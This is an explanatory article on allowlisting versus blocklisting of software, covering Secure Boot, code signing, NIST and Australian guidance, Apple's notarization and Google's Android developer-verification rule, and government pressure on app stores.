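# Allowlisting and blocklisting: two ways to restrict what a computer runs

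## How a computer decides whether to run a program

An allowlist names the programs that may run, and the computer blocks everything else. A blocklist names programs that may not run, or features that identify them, and the computer runs everything else. Older texts use the terms "whitelist" and "blacklist". The iPhone works mainly by an allowlist, and antivirus software works mainly by a blocklist. The list keeper, who decides what goes on the list, may be the computer's owner, an employer, a vendor or a state.

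### Programs as data

Both methods are possible because a program is data. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a machine whose memory holds numbers, some of which are instructions. In the instruction 6809430217, the final 17 means addition and the other digits give two positions in memory, so the machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302. The machine stores this instruction in the same form as any other ten-digit number, such as a bank balance.

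If someone puts different numbers into the memory, the same machine does a different job. Turing concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new task, since one digital computer with enough storage and the right program for each task can do them all. Such a computer is called general-purpose because it can run any program that fits in it. The idea comes from Turing's 1936 description of a universal machine, a theoretical device that reads the description of another machine from a tape and imitates it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the imitated machine's program and the record of its behaviour are on the same tape, and the universal machine treats both as strings of letters to copy, compare, mark and erase.

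One program can read another and compare it with a list before the second one runs. But a general-purpose processor does not itself distinguish forbidden programs from permitted ones, so people have to add any restriction. In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow made this point about "appliances" such as games consoles. Their makers take a computer that can run every program and add mechanisms that keep the buyer from installing other software, rather than building a machine capable of only one task. Doctorow starts from this point to argue that banning a program requires spyware.

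### Where the check takes place

A computer can check a program at start-up, at installation, at launch or while the program runs. An iPhone checks at all four points. It checks its system software as it starts. Users outside the EU can install apps only from Apple's App Store, which accepts apps after automated and human review, according to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. When a user launches an app, the phone checks the libraries (files of shared code) that the app uses, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. While the app runs, the phone checks each block of executable code as it loads the block into memory.

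Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) observed in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, that most allowlisting products examine files in storage but do not ensure that the copy in memory stays unaltered. An attack that changes a program after launch can therefore get past many products for office computers.

All later checks depend on the start-up check, because software that loads early can disable whatever loads after it or feed it false information. Malware writers have exploited this with bootkits, which run before the operating system and out of reach of ordinary antivirus software. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) covers the main defence on PCs, Secure Boot, which checks each piece of start-up software before running it. Most new machines have it switched on by default.

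### Hashes, signatures and the chain of trust

A computer needs a reliable way to tell one program from another. File names alone are not enough, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. File size is little better, since an attacker can craft a file of the expected length. A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, is much more reliable. It changes if any bit of the file changes, but not if someone renames or moves the file. A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so it is useful only if somebody already knows whether the file with that hash is good or bad.

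A digital signature connects a file to whoever vouches for it. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. To sign a program, the signer calculates its hash and uses the secret key to produce a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Attaching a signature to a program is called code signing, and it lets a computer check who vouched for the program and whether anyone has altered it since. A harmful program can still have a valid signature.

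No computer holds every developer's public key, so computers rely on certificates. A certificate is a statement, issued and signed by a body called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. A computer that trusts the authority can accept a program from a developer it has no record of. It uses the authority's key to check the certificate, then uses the developer's key in the certificate to check the program.

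The software that checks programs must itself be checked. The chain of checks starts at a root of trust, the hardware or first code that a computer relies on to check everything loaded after it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes this chain on a phone. The root is the Boot ROM, code built permanently into the chip during manufacture. It contains the public key of Apple's certificate authority and uses that key to check Apple's signature on the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader checks the kernel, the operating system's core, and the kernel requires every app to have a signature that depends on an Apple-issued certificate. If a start-up check fails, the phone stops in a repair mode, and its owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

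A fault early in the chain undermines everything after it, as in two cases the NSA describes. In the first, PKFail, vendors mistakenly shipped computers with test certificates installed. Some of the matching secret keys had already leaked, so attackers could bypass Secure Boot. In the second, the BlackLotus bootkit exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader. Affected machines still showed Secure Boot as active and enforcing, but enforcement had stopped at the bootloader.

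Remote attestation lets an outside party, rather than the computer itself, check what software the computer started, using a report signed by the computer's hardware. On PCs it relies on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component, often a separate chip, that holds secret keys. As the computer starts, it stores hashes of the start-up software in the TPM. The NSA's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance* (2017) describes this process stage by stage. The TPM can later sign the hashes. The outside party then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

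Attestation produces evidence but does not block anything by itself. Secure Boot blocks untrusted code but cannot by itself prove this to an outsider. A computer can have either one without the other, and the NSA warns that some administrators wrongly take TPM attestation as a sign that Secure Boot is on.

### What happens to an unknown program

Allowlists and blocklists differ in how they treat a program that nobody has judged. A computer with an allowlist blocks the program, which engineers call default deny, while a computer with a blocklist runs it, which is default allow. Both methods run programs that have been correctly judged to be good and block those correctly judged to be malware.

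There are some intermediate settings. Sedgewick and colleagues use "graylist" for items not yet known to be benign or malicious, and they describe products that ask the user or an administrator to accept or reject each one. They also describe an audit mode, in which the computer runs everything and keeps a log. Organisations use it mainly to try out an allowlist before enforcing it.

Any of these policies will sometimes refuse a good program, which is a false positive, or run a bad one, which is a false negative. Default deny leads mostly to false positives and default allow mostly to false negatives, but each can lead to both. A scanner using a blocklist can mistake a harmless program for a forbidden one. An allowlist made by recording everything on a computer that already has malware will include the malware, so Sedgewick and colleagues advise starting from a freshly built machine that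 no ordinary user has touched. People notice false positives sooner, because someone who cannot open a program needed for work will complain within minutes, while malware can run for a long time without giving any sign.

### A small example

Suppose a computer has 30 good programs and an allowlist containing the hash of each. A second computer has the same 30 programs and a blocklist of known malware that matches none of them. All 30 run on both computers. Each computer then receives three new files: an update to one of the 30 programs, a program the owner wrote that morning, and a piece of malware that no security company has seen.

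| New file | Computer with an allowlist of 30 hashes | Computer with a blocklist of known malware |
|---|---|---|
| Update to an approved program | Refuses it (error) | Runs it |
| Program the owner wrote that morning | Refuses it (error) | Runs it |
| New malware | Refuses it | Runs it (error) |

The allowlist computer refuses the owner's program, the update and the malware because their hashes are not among the 30 on its list. Even a one-line correction gives the updated program a new hash. The blocklist computer runs all three because none of them matches an entry. Default deny makes two errors here and default allow makes one, but these counts mean little without weighing the harm each error could do. Refusing the owner's program may waste a morning. Refusing the update could be worse if it repairs a security flaw and the flawed version, which is still on the allowlist, stays in use.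 Running the malware might let it steal or destroy everything on the machine.

List keepers can avoid some of these errors by changing what the list records. If the allowlist names trusted publishers instead of hashes, the update runs at once because it has the same publisher's signature as the old version. But everything else from that publisher runs too, including old versions with known flaws. List keepers can also name a trusted updater, such as the office's patch-management software, so that any file it installs is added to the allowlist automatically. An attacker who takes over the updater can then approve files too.

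The owner's program has no outside publisher. An owner who controls the list can add the program's hash, but has to add a new one after every edit. Creating a signing key, adding it to the allowlist and signing each version is less work. Sedgewick and colleagues note that organisations can do this for software they write in-house. The malware stays blocked under all of these rules unless its maker gets a trusted signature, compromises the updater, or delivers it as a script for an approved interpreter, a program that carries out instructions from another file.

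A computer that uses a blocklist will run new malware until someone identifies it and the list's maintainer sends out an entry for it. If that entry is only a hash, changing one bit of the malware evades it, so scanners also look for other signs.

If the computer asked its owner, the owner could identify the morning's program because they know exactly what it is. They probably couldn't judge an unfamiliar file with a plausible name, since they would have almost no information about it.

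### Mixed systems and list keepers

Most real systems combine the two methods. Secure Boot, for example, has both a blocklist and an allowlist, each made up of hashes and certificates. The computer first checks each piece of start-up software against the blocklist and does not run it if it matches. Otherwise, the computer checks the allowlist and runs the software only if it matches, so the default is deny.

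A default-deny system still needs a blocklist because one certificate on the allowlist can approve many files, and people later discover that some of them are dangerous. Withdrawing trust after approval is called revocation. The NSA reports that after BlackLotus, the bootloader hashes that needed blocking exceeded the blocklist memory on many devices. A PC may also apply default deny to its start-up software and then, once the operating system is running, allow any application that its antivirus scanner does not recognise as malware.

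Who controls the list is separate from whether the computer allows or blocks programs by default. Under Secure Boot, a computer accepts a change to either list only if it is signed with a key authorized for that purpose, and the holder of another key, the platform key, controls which keys are authorized. On a typical PC, the vendor set the platform key, and both the vendor and Microsoft can sign changes. An owner with the necessary skill can take control by installing different keys, though the NSA finds that most owners are content with Microsoft's decisions. iPhone owners have no equivalent option. An employer can write its own apps for staff iPhones, but the first time an employee opens one, the phone must confirm with Apple that the app may run.

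In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) calls the two arrangements "lockdown" and "certainty". Under lockdown, the TPM comes with keys that somebody else chose, and the computer will not start software unless it is signed with one of them. Under certainty, the owner chooses the keys, the computer reports whose signatures it has found, and the owner decides what to run. Both use the same cryptography. Doctorow favours certainty, but concedes that it does little for people who use computers they do not own, such as employees with a company laptop, because the owner is another outside party to them. The owner is also not always the obvious choice to control the keys. Doctorow expects that if the US aviation regulator required particular software on a Boeing 747, it would want sole control of the signing keys. A state agency would then decide what software an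 airline's computer could run.

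## The case for running only approved programs

*The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), by Marcus Ranum, an early designer of firewalls, argues for allowlisting. Two of the six ideas are "Default Permit", Ranum's term for default allow, and "Enumerating Badness", or trying to list everything harmful. Ranum thought people should list the good programs instead, because each user needs so few.

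### Thirty programs against 75,000 viruses

Blocklisting made sense when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, because administrators could study and block each one. Early firewalls blocked a few risky services and let all other traffic through. But whenever someone found a flaw in a service that was still open, administrators had to decide whether to block it, ideally before an attacker got in. Ranum says this approach stopped being useful around 1992, when harmful software on the Internet began to far outnumber harmless software.

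By 2005 a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his computer. Allowing only those 30 to run would stop viruses, spyware and remote-control trojans, which let an outsider operate the machine. It would also stop attacks that use preinstalled software he rarely opens.

Ranum supports this with two examples from other parts of security. A client with an online banking site wanted to divert known attacks away from its servers. Ranum persuaded them to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and he reports that the site held up well. In 1994 he wrote software to search a firewall's logs for trouble. The first version looked for events on a list of bad signs. The second threw away entries known to be uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest, which turned up faults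 that Ranum would never have thought to look for. These are one practitioner's anecdotes, and neither concerns programs on a PC, but they illustrate that default deny appeals to security engineers because it can catch problems nobody predicted.

Comparing 75,000 with 30 exaggerates the difference in work, however. An antivirus company compiles one list for all its customers, whereas each owner needs a separate list of good programs. Ranum recognised that people pay $29.95 a year to avoid that job. The difference is also smaller for new entries than for the initial lists. Ranum cited industry estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month. If the allowlist consisted of hashes and each of the 30 applications had one update a month, the owner would have to add 30 entries a month. The blocklist would then need about 7 to 23 times as many new entries as the allowlist, although it started out 2,500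 times as long.

A better reason to prefer the allowlist is that it can be complete. An owner can in principle know every program the computer needs, but nobody can know every harmful program, because attackers write new ones to evade the existing lists. In their NIST handbook, Sedgewick and colleagues found that attackers increasingly tailored malware to particular targets, which made traditional detection "largely ineffective". They expected allowlisting to stop unknown malware much more reliably.

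### What to record about each program

An allowlist has to identify programs by something that attackers cannot easily copy and that administrators can keep up to date. These aims conflict. The table lists the main options that Sedgewick and colleagues discuss.

| What the list records | How an attacker could get past it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Path (the folder that holds the file) | Put a malicious file in the folder | Little, since updates rarely change the folder |
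| File name | Give a malicious file an approved name | Little, since updates rarely change the name |
| File size | Make a malicious file the same length | A new entry whenever an update changes the size |
| Hash | Get a malicious file onto the list, or exploit an old version still listed | A new entry for every version, and removal of flawed old ones |
| Publisher's signature | Steal the publisher's key, or exploit a flawed program from the same publisher | A new entry only for a new publisher or a new key |

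Path rules are weak unless the computer stops ordinary users from adding files to the approved folders. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, shows how fiddly this can be in its guidance on AppLocker, an older Microsoft tool. The agency's basic rules allow any program in the main Windows folder, but an attacker may be able to save a file in some of its subfolders for temporary files, scheduled tasks and printing. The rule for ordinary programs therefore has five exceptions, and the rule for scripts has eleven.

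The directorate accepts hash rules, path rules with proper permissions, and publisher rules that also name the product, since a rule naming only the publisher could approve everything a large software company has signed. The directorate rejects rules based on file names or anything else that is easy to change.

Sedgewick and colleagues consider combining signatures with hashes the most accurate method, but also a lot of work. For each patch, the administrator checks the publisher's signature to confirm that the patch is genuine, then adds its hash to the list. In 2015 this was often impossible because many publishers did not sign their files. The administrator also has to decide which kinds of file to cover. Most products can check libraries, scripts and browser plug-ins as well as ordinary programs, but some can only allow or block all scripts of a given type.

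### From inventory to enforcement

An organisation that wants an allowlist first finds out what software it runs. It can obtain descriptions of known good applications from a vendor and add its in-house programs, or it can record everything on a clean machine. It then decides how strictly to enforce the list on different machines. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest that it might block unapproved software on higher-risk machines and only log it on the others. It may not find one product that works on all its operating systems, so it also needs a way to grant waivers and manage the risk they create.

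Next, the organisation tests the list in audit mode, and administrators read the logs to find legitimate programs missing from the list. The test should include software updates. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that a product may be unsuitable if administrators have to switch it off to install security patches.

Enforcement begins on a small number of machines because a problem on one machine will probably occur on many others, and starting everywhere at once could overwhelm the servers that manage the list. A gradual start also gives the help desk time to learn the system. Some employees will find the software and disable it, so many products run invisibly.

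After that, staff continually add new and updated programs, remove old versions with known flaws, and correct mistakes by hand when the automatic methods fail. They also work through the programs that nobody has judged yet. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to check their rules at least once a year.

Suppliers still recommend much the same sequence. In November 2026 the security company LimaCharlie (2026) released a tool for Windows and Mac computers. The company tells customers to write a list, watch what the list would block, and turn on blocking "when the reports go quiet".

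The Australian Signals Directorate does not count an office portal that offers approved programs as application control. On its own, such a portal does not stop employees from running programs they got elsewhere. The directorate also excludes filtering downloads and checking a program's reputation with an online service before running it. It tells organisations to keep their antivirus software, although Ranum regarded antivirus products as a prime example of enumerating badness.

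### The tools available now

Ranum complained in 2005 that operating systems had almost no support for listing good programs. Windows now includes App Control for Business, formerly called Windows Defender Application Control. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, it restricts code in the kernel as well as in ordinary applications. It can also use virtualisation, which isolates part of the system, to stop an attacker with administrator rights from turning it off. On Linux, the tool fapolicyd can allow whatever the system's package manager installed, so administrators do not have to list those files.

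Google wrote Santa, an open-source tool for Macs. Its monitor mode blocks only programs on a blocklist, and its lockdown mode allows only programs on an allowlist. An organisation can therefore start with default allow and move to default deny without changing products. Google stopped maintaining Santa in 2025, and North Pole Security now develops its own version.

### How many organisations manage it

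Australia publishes figures on how many of its government bodies have working application control. Application control is one of the Essential Eight, a set of protective measures that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. Each measure has maturity levels from 0 to 3, and since July 2022 the government has required departments and other "non-corporate" bodies to reach Level 2 in all eight.

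The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that 57% of Australian government bodies were at Level 2 or higher for application control in 2022–23, 36% in 2023–24 and 48% in 2024–25. Only 22% reached Level 2 in all eight measures that year.

In November 2023 the directorate made Level 2 harder to reach, so the fall after 2022–23 does not mean that organisations gave up on allowlists. It put more emphasis on yearly reviews of the rules and began to require a blocklist previously required only at Level 3. Microsoft compiles this list of legitimate programs that attackers can misuse, many of which an ordinary allowlist would approve. Even Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a programmer's blog post endorsing Ranum's essay, accepts blocklists for "spot fixes", though it calls them "fatally flawed" as the main defence.

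The 48% only roughly measures compliance, because 79 of the survey's 180 respondents were corporate bodies or government companies that the rule does not bind. Respondents also assessed themselves, and they could count alternative measures that gave equivalent protection. Still, 48% is low three years after the requirement took effect, given that many of the respondents had to comply.

These bodies had more trouble with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, than with allowlisting. Only 34% reached Level 2 for multi-factor authentication, and 46% did so for restricting administrators' privileges. Old technology hindered 59% of respondents in implementing the Essential Eight as a whole. When the Australian Signals Directorate asked for the main reason they kept it, respondents most often cited a lack of dedicated funding.

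These figures show how many bodies use application control, but not how many infections it prevents. The Australian Signals Directorate rates it among the most effective protections available. The directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* explains that the model draws on the agency's experience of threat intelligence, incident response and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. People who investigate real break-ins are well placed to make that judgement, but to weigh the benefit against the cost, an organisation would also need an estimate of how many fewer infections to expect, which the rating does not include.

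The requirement may soon change. In October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate launched a successor to the Essential Eight. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) describes it as giving organisations more freedom in how they achieve security. For now, the agency's *ASD Essentials* announcement tells organisations to keep meeting their existing obligations.

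### Upkeep and blocked work

Ranum expected IT executives to object that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every application. He replied by asking how someone could be a chief technology officer without knowing what the technology was doing. He has a point, since a company cannot plan its capacity or prepare for disasters without a rough idea of what it runs. But an allowlist requires more than a rough idea, because it must cover every file that a program needs, including those in the latest update.

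Soon after the essay appeared, the security writer Daniel Miessler responded that default deny was "a great idea" but compared it to wishing that all programmers were security experts. Administrators look after systems that other people chose and software that other people wrote. Many can barely get permission to install patches, so they have no chance of changing how the whole organisation approaches security. Miessler thought Ranum's ideas belonged in the design of future products and were of little use to someone already running a network.

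Miessler's objection is about administrators' power and resources, and he does not dispute that an allowlist would work. Part of his objection is weaker now than in 2005, because Microsoft has built the controls into Windows, as he hoped designers would, and a government rule gives Australian administrators a strong argument to take to management. The Australian figures suggest that the controls and the rule are not enough without money and staff.

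Sedgewick and colleagues accept that an allowlist needs dedicated staff, much as a company's antivirus system does. They argue that it can still cost less in the long run if it prevents enough incidents, because cleaning up after an infection is also expensive. They give no figures. Whether an allowlist saves money will depend on how often an organisation would otherwise suffer infections and how much damage each would do.

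In a factory or power station, the computers that control machinery must keep working even during an attack, and mistakenly blocking a program could interrupt them. These computers also often use unusual hardware and software that allowlisting products do not support. But they run only a few specialised programs, so Sedgewick and colleagues find that some are easier to manage with an allowlist than office computers are. A public kiosk that needs only a web browser is even easier to manage, since nobody has a legitimate reason to install anything on it.

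Another way to reduce blocked work is to let programs run with limited access. Dinis Cruz (2005), in *Hacking*, a mailing-list reply to the essay, agreed with Ranum about default permit but saw a bigger problem in all-or-nothing choices, such as whether a program may run with full privileges. A computer could instead run an unfamiliar program without access to the owner's files or the network. The program might still do some harm, but less, and the owner would not have to wait for approval.

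### Programmers and home users

Allowlists are especially awkward for programmers, who may compile their source code into a program the computer can run every hour or more often. No administrator can approve every new hash by hand.

The organisation can get around this in several ways, each with a weakness. It can sign every version automatically with its own key, but malware on the programmer's machine may then get itself signed. It can approve the folder where new versions go, but malware that can write to the folder can run from it. Or it can trust the compiler, so that the computer automatically approves whatever the compiler produces. Santa has a type of rule for this. An attacker would then have to give the compiler malicious source code, which is not difficult for someone who already controls the programmer's account. Programmers also need interpreters, which can run code that is not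 on the list.

An organisation could leave programmers' machines in audit mode and enforce the list everywhere else, which would let the programmers keep working and protect most of the staff. But a programmer's computer is an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it may be able to tamper with software the organisation trusts.

Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlisting generally infeasible on home and small-office computers because nobody manages them centrally. Ranum's example was his own computer, but a list of 30 programs is manageable for a security expert like him because he knows what each one does, and most home users lack that knowledge.

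Sedgewick and colleagues were also doubtful about allowlisting on phones that users manage themselves, since people install so many apps and the apps change so often. They found it more promising where an employer controls the app store, because its staff can approve an app once, centrally, instead of configuring thousands of phones to recognise each new version. Apple had been approving apps centrally for the general public since it opened the App Store in 2008.

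## Code signing, notarization and developer registration

When a vendor approves software for all its customers, the customers no longer have to judge unfamiliar programs themselves, but they have to accept the vendor's decisions. Apple and Google both keep allowlists of this kind, and approval means something different on each system. On an iPhone, it means Apple has reviewed the app. On a Mac, it means Apple has scanned the program and found no known malware. On Android phones, under rules Google began to enforce in September 2026, it means Google knows who the developer is.

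### iPhones

Anyone who wants to publish an iPhone app first registers with Apple, which verifies the identity of the person or company before issuing a certificate. Apple regards this check as a protection in itself, since people are less likely to submit malware under their own names. The developer then signs the app and submits it to the App Store. Apple says it reviews apps to check that they generally work as described and have no obvious bugs or other notable problems. Its store rules also cover matters such as payments and offensive content, so Apple can refuse an app that is safe.

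The phone then enforces Apple's decision. It keeps checking signatures while an app runs, so the app cannot pass review and later download machine code that Apple has never seen, or rewrite its own code. Apple also gives each developer a team identifier of ten letters and digits and includes it in the certificate. An app can load only Apple's libraries and libraries with the same team identifier, which keeps other developers' code out of its memory.

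These rules apply to the owner's own programs too, so people have to register with Apple before they can run a program they wrote on their own iPhone. Businesses can apply to a separate scheme for apps that only their staff will use, which do not go through the App Store. The business gets a provisioning profile, a file that permits its apps to run on the devices it authorises. Each employee has to approve the profile in the phone's settings, unless the employer manages the phone and installs the app remotely.

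Since 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, has required Apple to let people install iPhone apps from other stores. Apple still checks those apps, but against fewer rules. The law has therefore loosened Apple's control over where people get apps more than its control over what code an iPhone will run.

### Macs

Six Colors, a site about Apple products, describes the Mac as an old-school "general computing" platform whose owners can install any software from any source. Apple has added restrictions gradually. Code signing on Macs was voluntary at first. According to *OCSP*, a series of articles on the Mac site The Eclectic Light Company, signing became important in 2012, when Apple introduced Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded software. Notarization followed in 2018. Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, Gatekeeper has by default required new software from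 outside the App Store to be both signed and notarized.

Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* distinguishes code signing from notarization. The developer's signature, which relies on a certificate from Apple, reveals any tampering. Notarization proves that Apple checked a copy of the program for malware and found none that it knew of. Anyone in the distribution chain can submit a program for notarization without affecting the developer's signature.

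Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* requires developers to turn on the "hardened runtime" before notarization, which limits what code a program can load or create as it runs. They must also include a secure timestamp in the signature and turn off a permission used for debugging. After the developer uploads the program, an automated system scans it for malicious content and signing faults, usually in less than an hour. Apple states that this "is not App Review", and nobody considers whether the program is useful, well made or in good taste.

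If the scan finds no problem, Apple issues a ticket. Apple's *A Peek Behind the Code Signing Curtain* describes the ticket as a set of the program's hashes, signed by the notary service. Apple publishes the ticket online, and the developer can also attach a copy to the program, which Apple calls stapling.

Notarization is therefore an allowlist that Apple compiles with a blocklist. A Mac accepts only the hashes that Apple has approved, but Apple approves any hash unless the scan recognises something bad. New malware that the scan misses gets a ticket. Unlike an ordinary antivirus company, Apple gets a copy of each version, usually before the public does, and has a record of everything submitted under each developer's key. If a thief uses a developer's key to sign malware, the developer can search the record for versions that are not genuine and ask Apple to revoke their tickets.

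When someone opens a downloaded program for the first time, Gatekeeper checks the signature and the ticket, then displays a message asking whether to go ahead. If the program has no ticket, the Mac blocks it and displays a warning that Apple could not check it for malware. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* tells owners who want to overrule this to go to the Privacy & Security settings, click "Open Anyway" and confirm. The Mac then saves the program as an exception. On older versions of macOS, Apple gave owners a quicker method, which was to hold down the Control key, click the program and choose "Open".

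A Mac's owner can tighten the rules to allow only App Store software, or turn Gatekeeper off entirely, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*. An employer that manages the Mac can remove both options. The Mac moves known malware to the bin, a harsher response than it gives to an unknown program.

Programmers hardly notice these requirements while they work. In a 2019 talk, Apple told developers that local development "remains completely unchanged" and that they would keep control of signing and distribution. Mac owners can run programs they wrote themselves without sending Apple a copy. They need notarization only if they want to give those programs to other people without making them click through warnings.

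### Android's new registration rule

Android phones have long let their owners sideload apps, which means installing them from outside the phone's main app store, such as from a website. Every Android app already had a signature, but developers could create their own signing keys without identifying themselves. The signature showed that an update came from the same developer as the original app.

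In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to identify themselves. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review what the app contains. Frey, a Google vice president, said the aim was to stop repeat offenders. When Google takes down a harmful app, its maker can publish much the same app under a new name. Requiring a new verified identity each time makes this slower and more expensive. Google is using an allowlist of developers to make its blocklist of harmful apps harder to evade.

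According to Google's *Android developer verification*, developers who distribute apps only outside the Google Play store must open an account and pay $25. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that they must also give Google a legal name, address and contact details, and may have to upload a government ID. A company also needs an identification number from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet, which can take 28 days to arrive. The developer then registers each app's package name, the unique name Android uses to identify it, and the fingerprint of the signing key. To prove ownership, the developer uploads a copy of the app signed with that key, but keeps the secret key. Most developers on Google Play had already identified themselves, and Google registered 99% of the store's apps automatically.

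On the phone, a new system service checks whether an app has a registered developer before the phone installs or updates it. Google's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that once the rule covers an unregistered app, the phone will no longer update it in the normal way, even if the owner installed it years ago. The owner could then be stuck with an old version that has a known security flaw.

### Where the rule applies

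The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google chose these countries because app scams are a particular problem there. Frey had originally said that every app installed in them would need a verified developer by then. Google later narrowed the first phase to seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and the stores run by Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. People in the four countries can sideload unregistered apps or get them from other stores exactly as before.

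Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, reported that the worldwide expansion will begin in January 2027 with the same seven stores. Over several months, Google will extend it to every source of apps on certified Android devices running Android 7 or later. Certified devices, which come with Google's services, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to F-Droid, a repository of free software for Android.

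Google has made several exceptions. Developers can install any app from a computer using Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool for testing software on a phone. Employers can put unregistered apps on the phones they manage, since their own administrators have vetted them. Google will not run the check in countries under sanctions, and accepts that users there will go without the protection. Students and hobbyists can open a free account without showing a government ID and share their apps with a limited number of devices. Google has raised this limit from 20 to 50, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

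### The 24-hour wait

Everyone else who wants to install an unregistered app has to use Google's "advanced flow". The owner turns on the phone's developer options, allows apps from unverified developers and confirms that nobody is pressuring them to do so. They then restart the phone, unlock it and wait 24 hours. After the wait, they confirm the choice with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN and allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The phone still shows a warning before each installation, which the owner can dismiss by tapping "Install Anyway". The owner has to repeat the wait only if the permission lapses, and installing through ADB requires no wait.

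Each step is meant to interrupt a scam in which a criminal phones the victim, invents an emergency and gives instructions for installing malware. Restarting the phone cuts off the call and any remote access the criminal has. The wait gives the victim time to calm down or ask somebody for advice. Google cites a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. The advanced flow could prevent only scams in which the victim installs a malicious app, and those figures do not measure how many victims had done so.

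The wait is a reasonable precaution, since owners can seldom judge an unfamiliar app, least of all when they are frightened. But it also delays people who know exactly what they are installing. In a poll by the news site Android Authority, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). These respondents probably know more about phones than the people Google is trying to protect.

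The table compares the three systems.

| | iPhone | Mac | Android phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What approval means | Apple has reviewed the app and identified its developer | Apple has scanned this exact version and found no known malware | Google has identified the developer |
| When the device checks | At installation, at launch and as the app runs | When someone first opens downloaded software | At installation and at each update |
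| How an owner can run an unapproved program | Register with Apple, for the owner's own programs only | Click "Open Anyway" for one program, or switch Gatekeeper off | Complete the advanced flow once, or install through ADB |

### Google's figures

Google says that developers have registered millions of apps, which account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide, so the rule will make no difference to most people most of the time. Pogorelec says the other 1% "is a small number unless the app is yours". Because Google counts installs, one very popular app outweighs thousands of obscure ones, and the figure doesn't show how many apps remain unregistered. The figure also includes installs from Google Play, where nearly every app was already covered. In June 2026, Google would say only that registered apps made up "a large majority" of installs from elsewhere.

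Google's main evidence for the rule is a comparison of malware from different sources. Frey reported in August 2025 that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources on the internet than on Google Play. By March 2026, Google had raised the figure to over 90 times. Neither announcement includes the underlying numbers or makes clear whether Google compared totals or rates per install.

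It is harder to tell how much of that risk registration would remove. Google has verified developers on its own store since 2023 and says this has kept out criminals. But Google Play also scans and reviews apps, which registration will not do for sideloaded ones, so those checks must account for some of the difference in malware between the store and sideloaded apps. Criminals may also register under stolen or borrowed identities. The first phase cannot answer the question because it leaves out sideloading, the source of most of the malware Google is worried about. Useful evidence should arrive during 2027, if Google publishes infection rates from before and after the rule reaches sideloaded apps.

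### Pressure on the list keeper

If a company can keep a program off millions of phones, governments that want the program gone have a reason to pressure that company. Apple has removed apps in two well-known cases of such pressure.

The app HKmap.live used reports from its users to show where police were during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Apple first rejected the app, then accepted it in early October. Within days the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, attacked Apple for the decision, and Apple removed the app. Apple said it had learned from the Hong Kong police's cybercrime unit that people were using the app to ambush officers and to commit crimes where there were no police. The app's developers replied that there was no evidence of this. iPhone users could still open the HKmap.live website in a browser.

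The ICEBlock app let people report nearby sightings of US immigration agents. Apple removed it from the App Store in October 2025 after the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, demanded its removal. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks associated with the app. The developer, Joshua Aaron, denied that the app endangered anyone and compared it to the speed-trap reports in Apple's own Maps app.

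Apple may have been right about the danger in either case, but it acted both times without a court order, so no judge reviewed the evidence first. Most iPhone owners had no other way to install the apps.

A government could also pressure a company that maintains a blocklist, such as an antivirus company, but the block would be easier to evade. The developer could change the program until the scanner no longer recognised it, and anyone could pass the new version on. Under Apple's allowlist, an iPhone would block an altered copy of ICEBlock, as it blocks new malware, because Apple hasn't approved it.

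### The campaign against registration

Keep Android Open, a campaign backed by more than 70 organisations in 23 countries, fears that registration will give Google similar power over Android. It tells governments that they are handing their "digital sovereignty" to a company that has removed legal apps to please authoritarian regimes. If Google removes an app from its store today, the developer can still offer it on a website. Once the rule covers sideloading, Google could also cancel the developer's registration, and each new user would have to complete the advanced flow or use ADB to install the app.

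The campaign also claims that phones will block all apps from unregistered developers, which is an exaggeration as long as those two routes exist. Its warning that the routes may not last is better supported. Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, which it can update without a new version of Android, so it could lengthen or remove the flow without asking owners.

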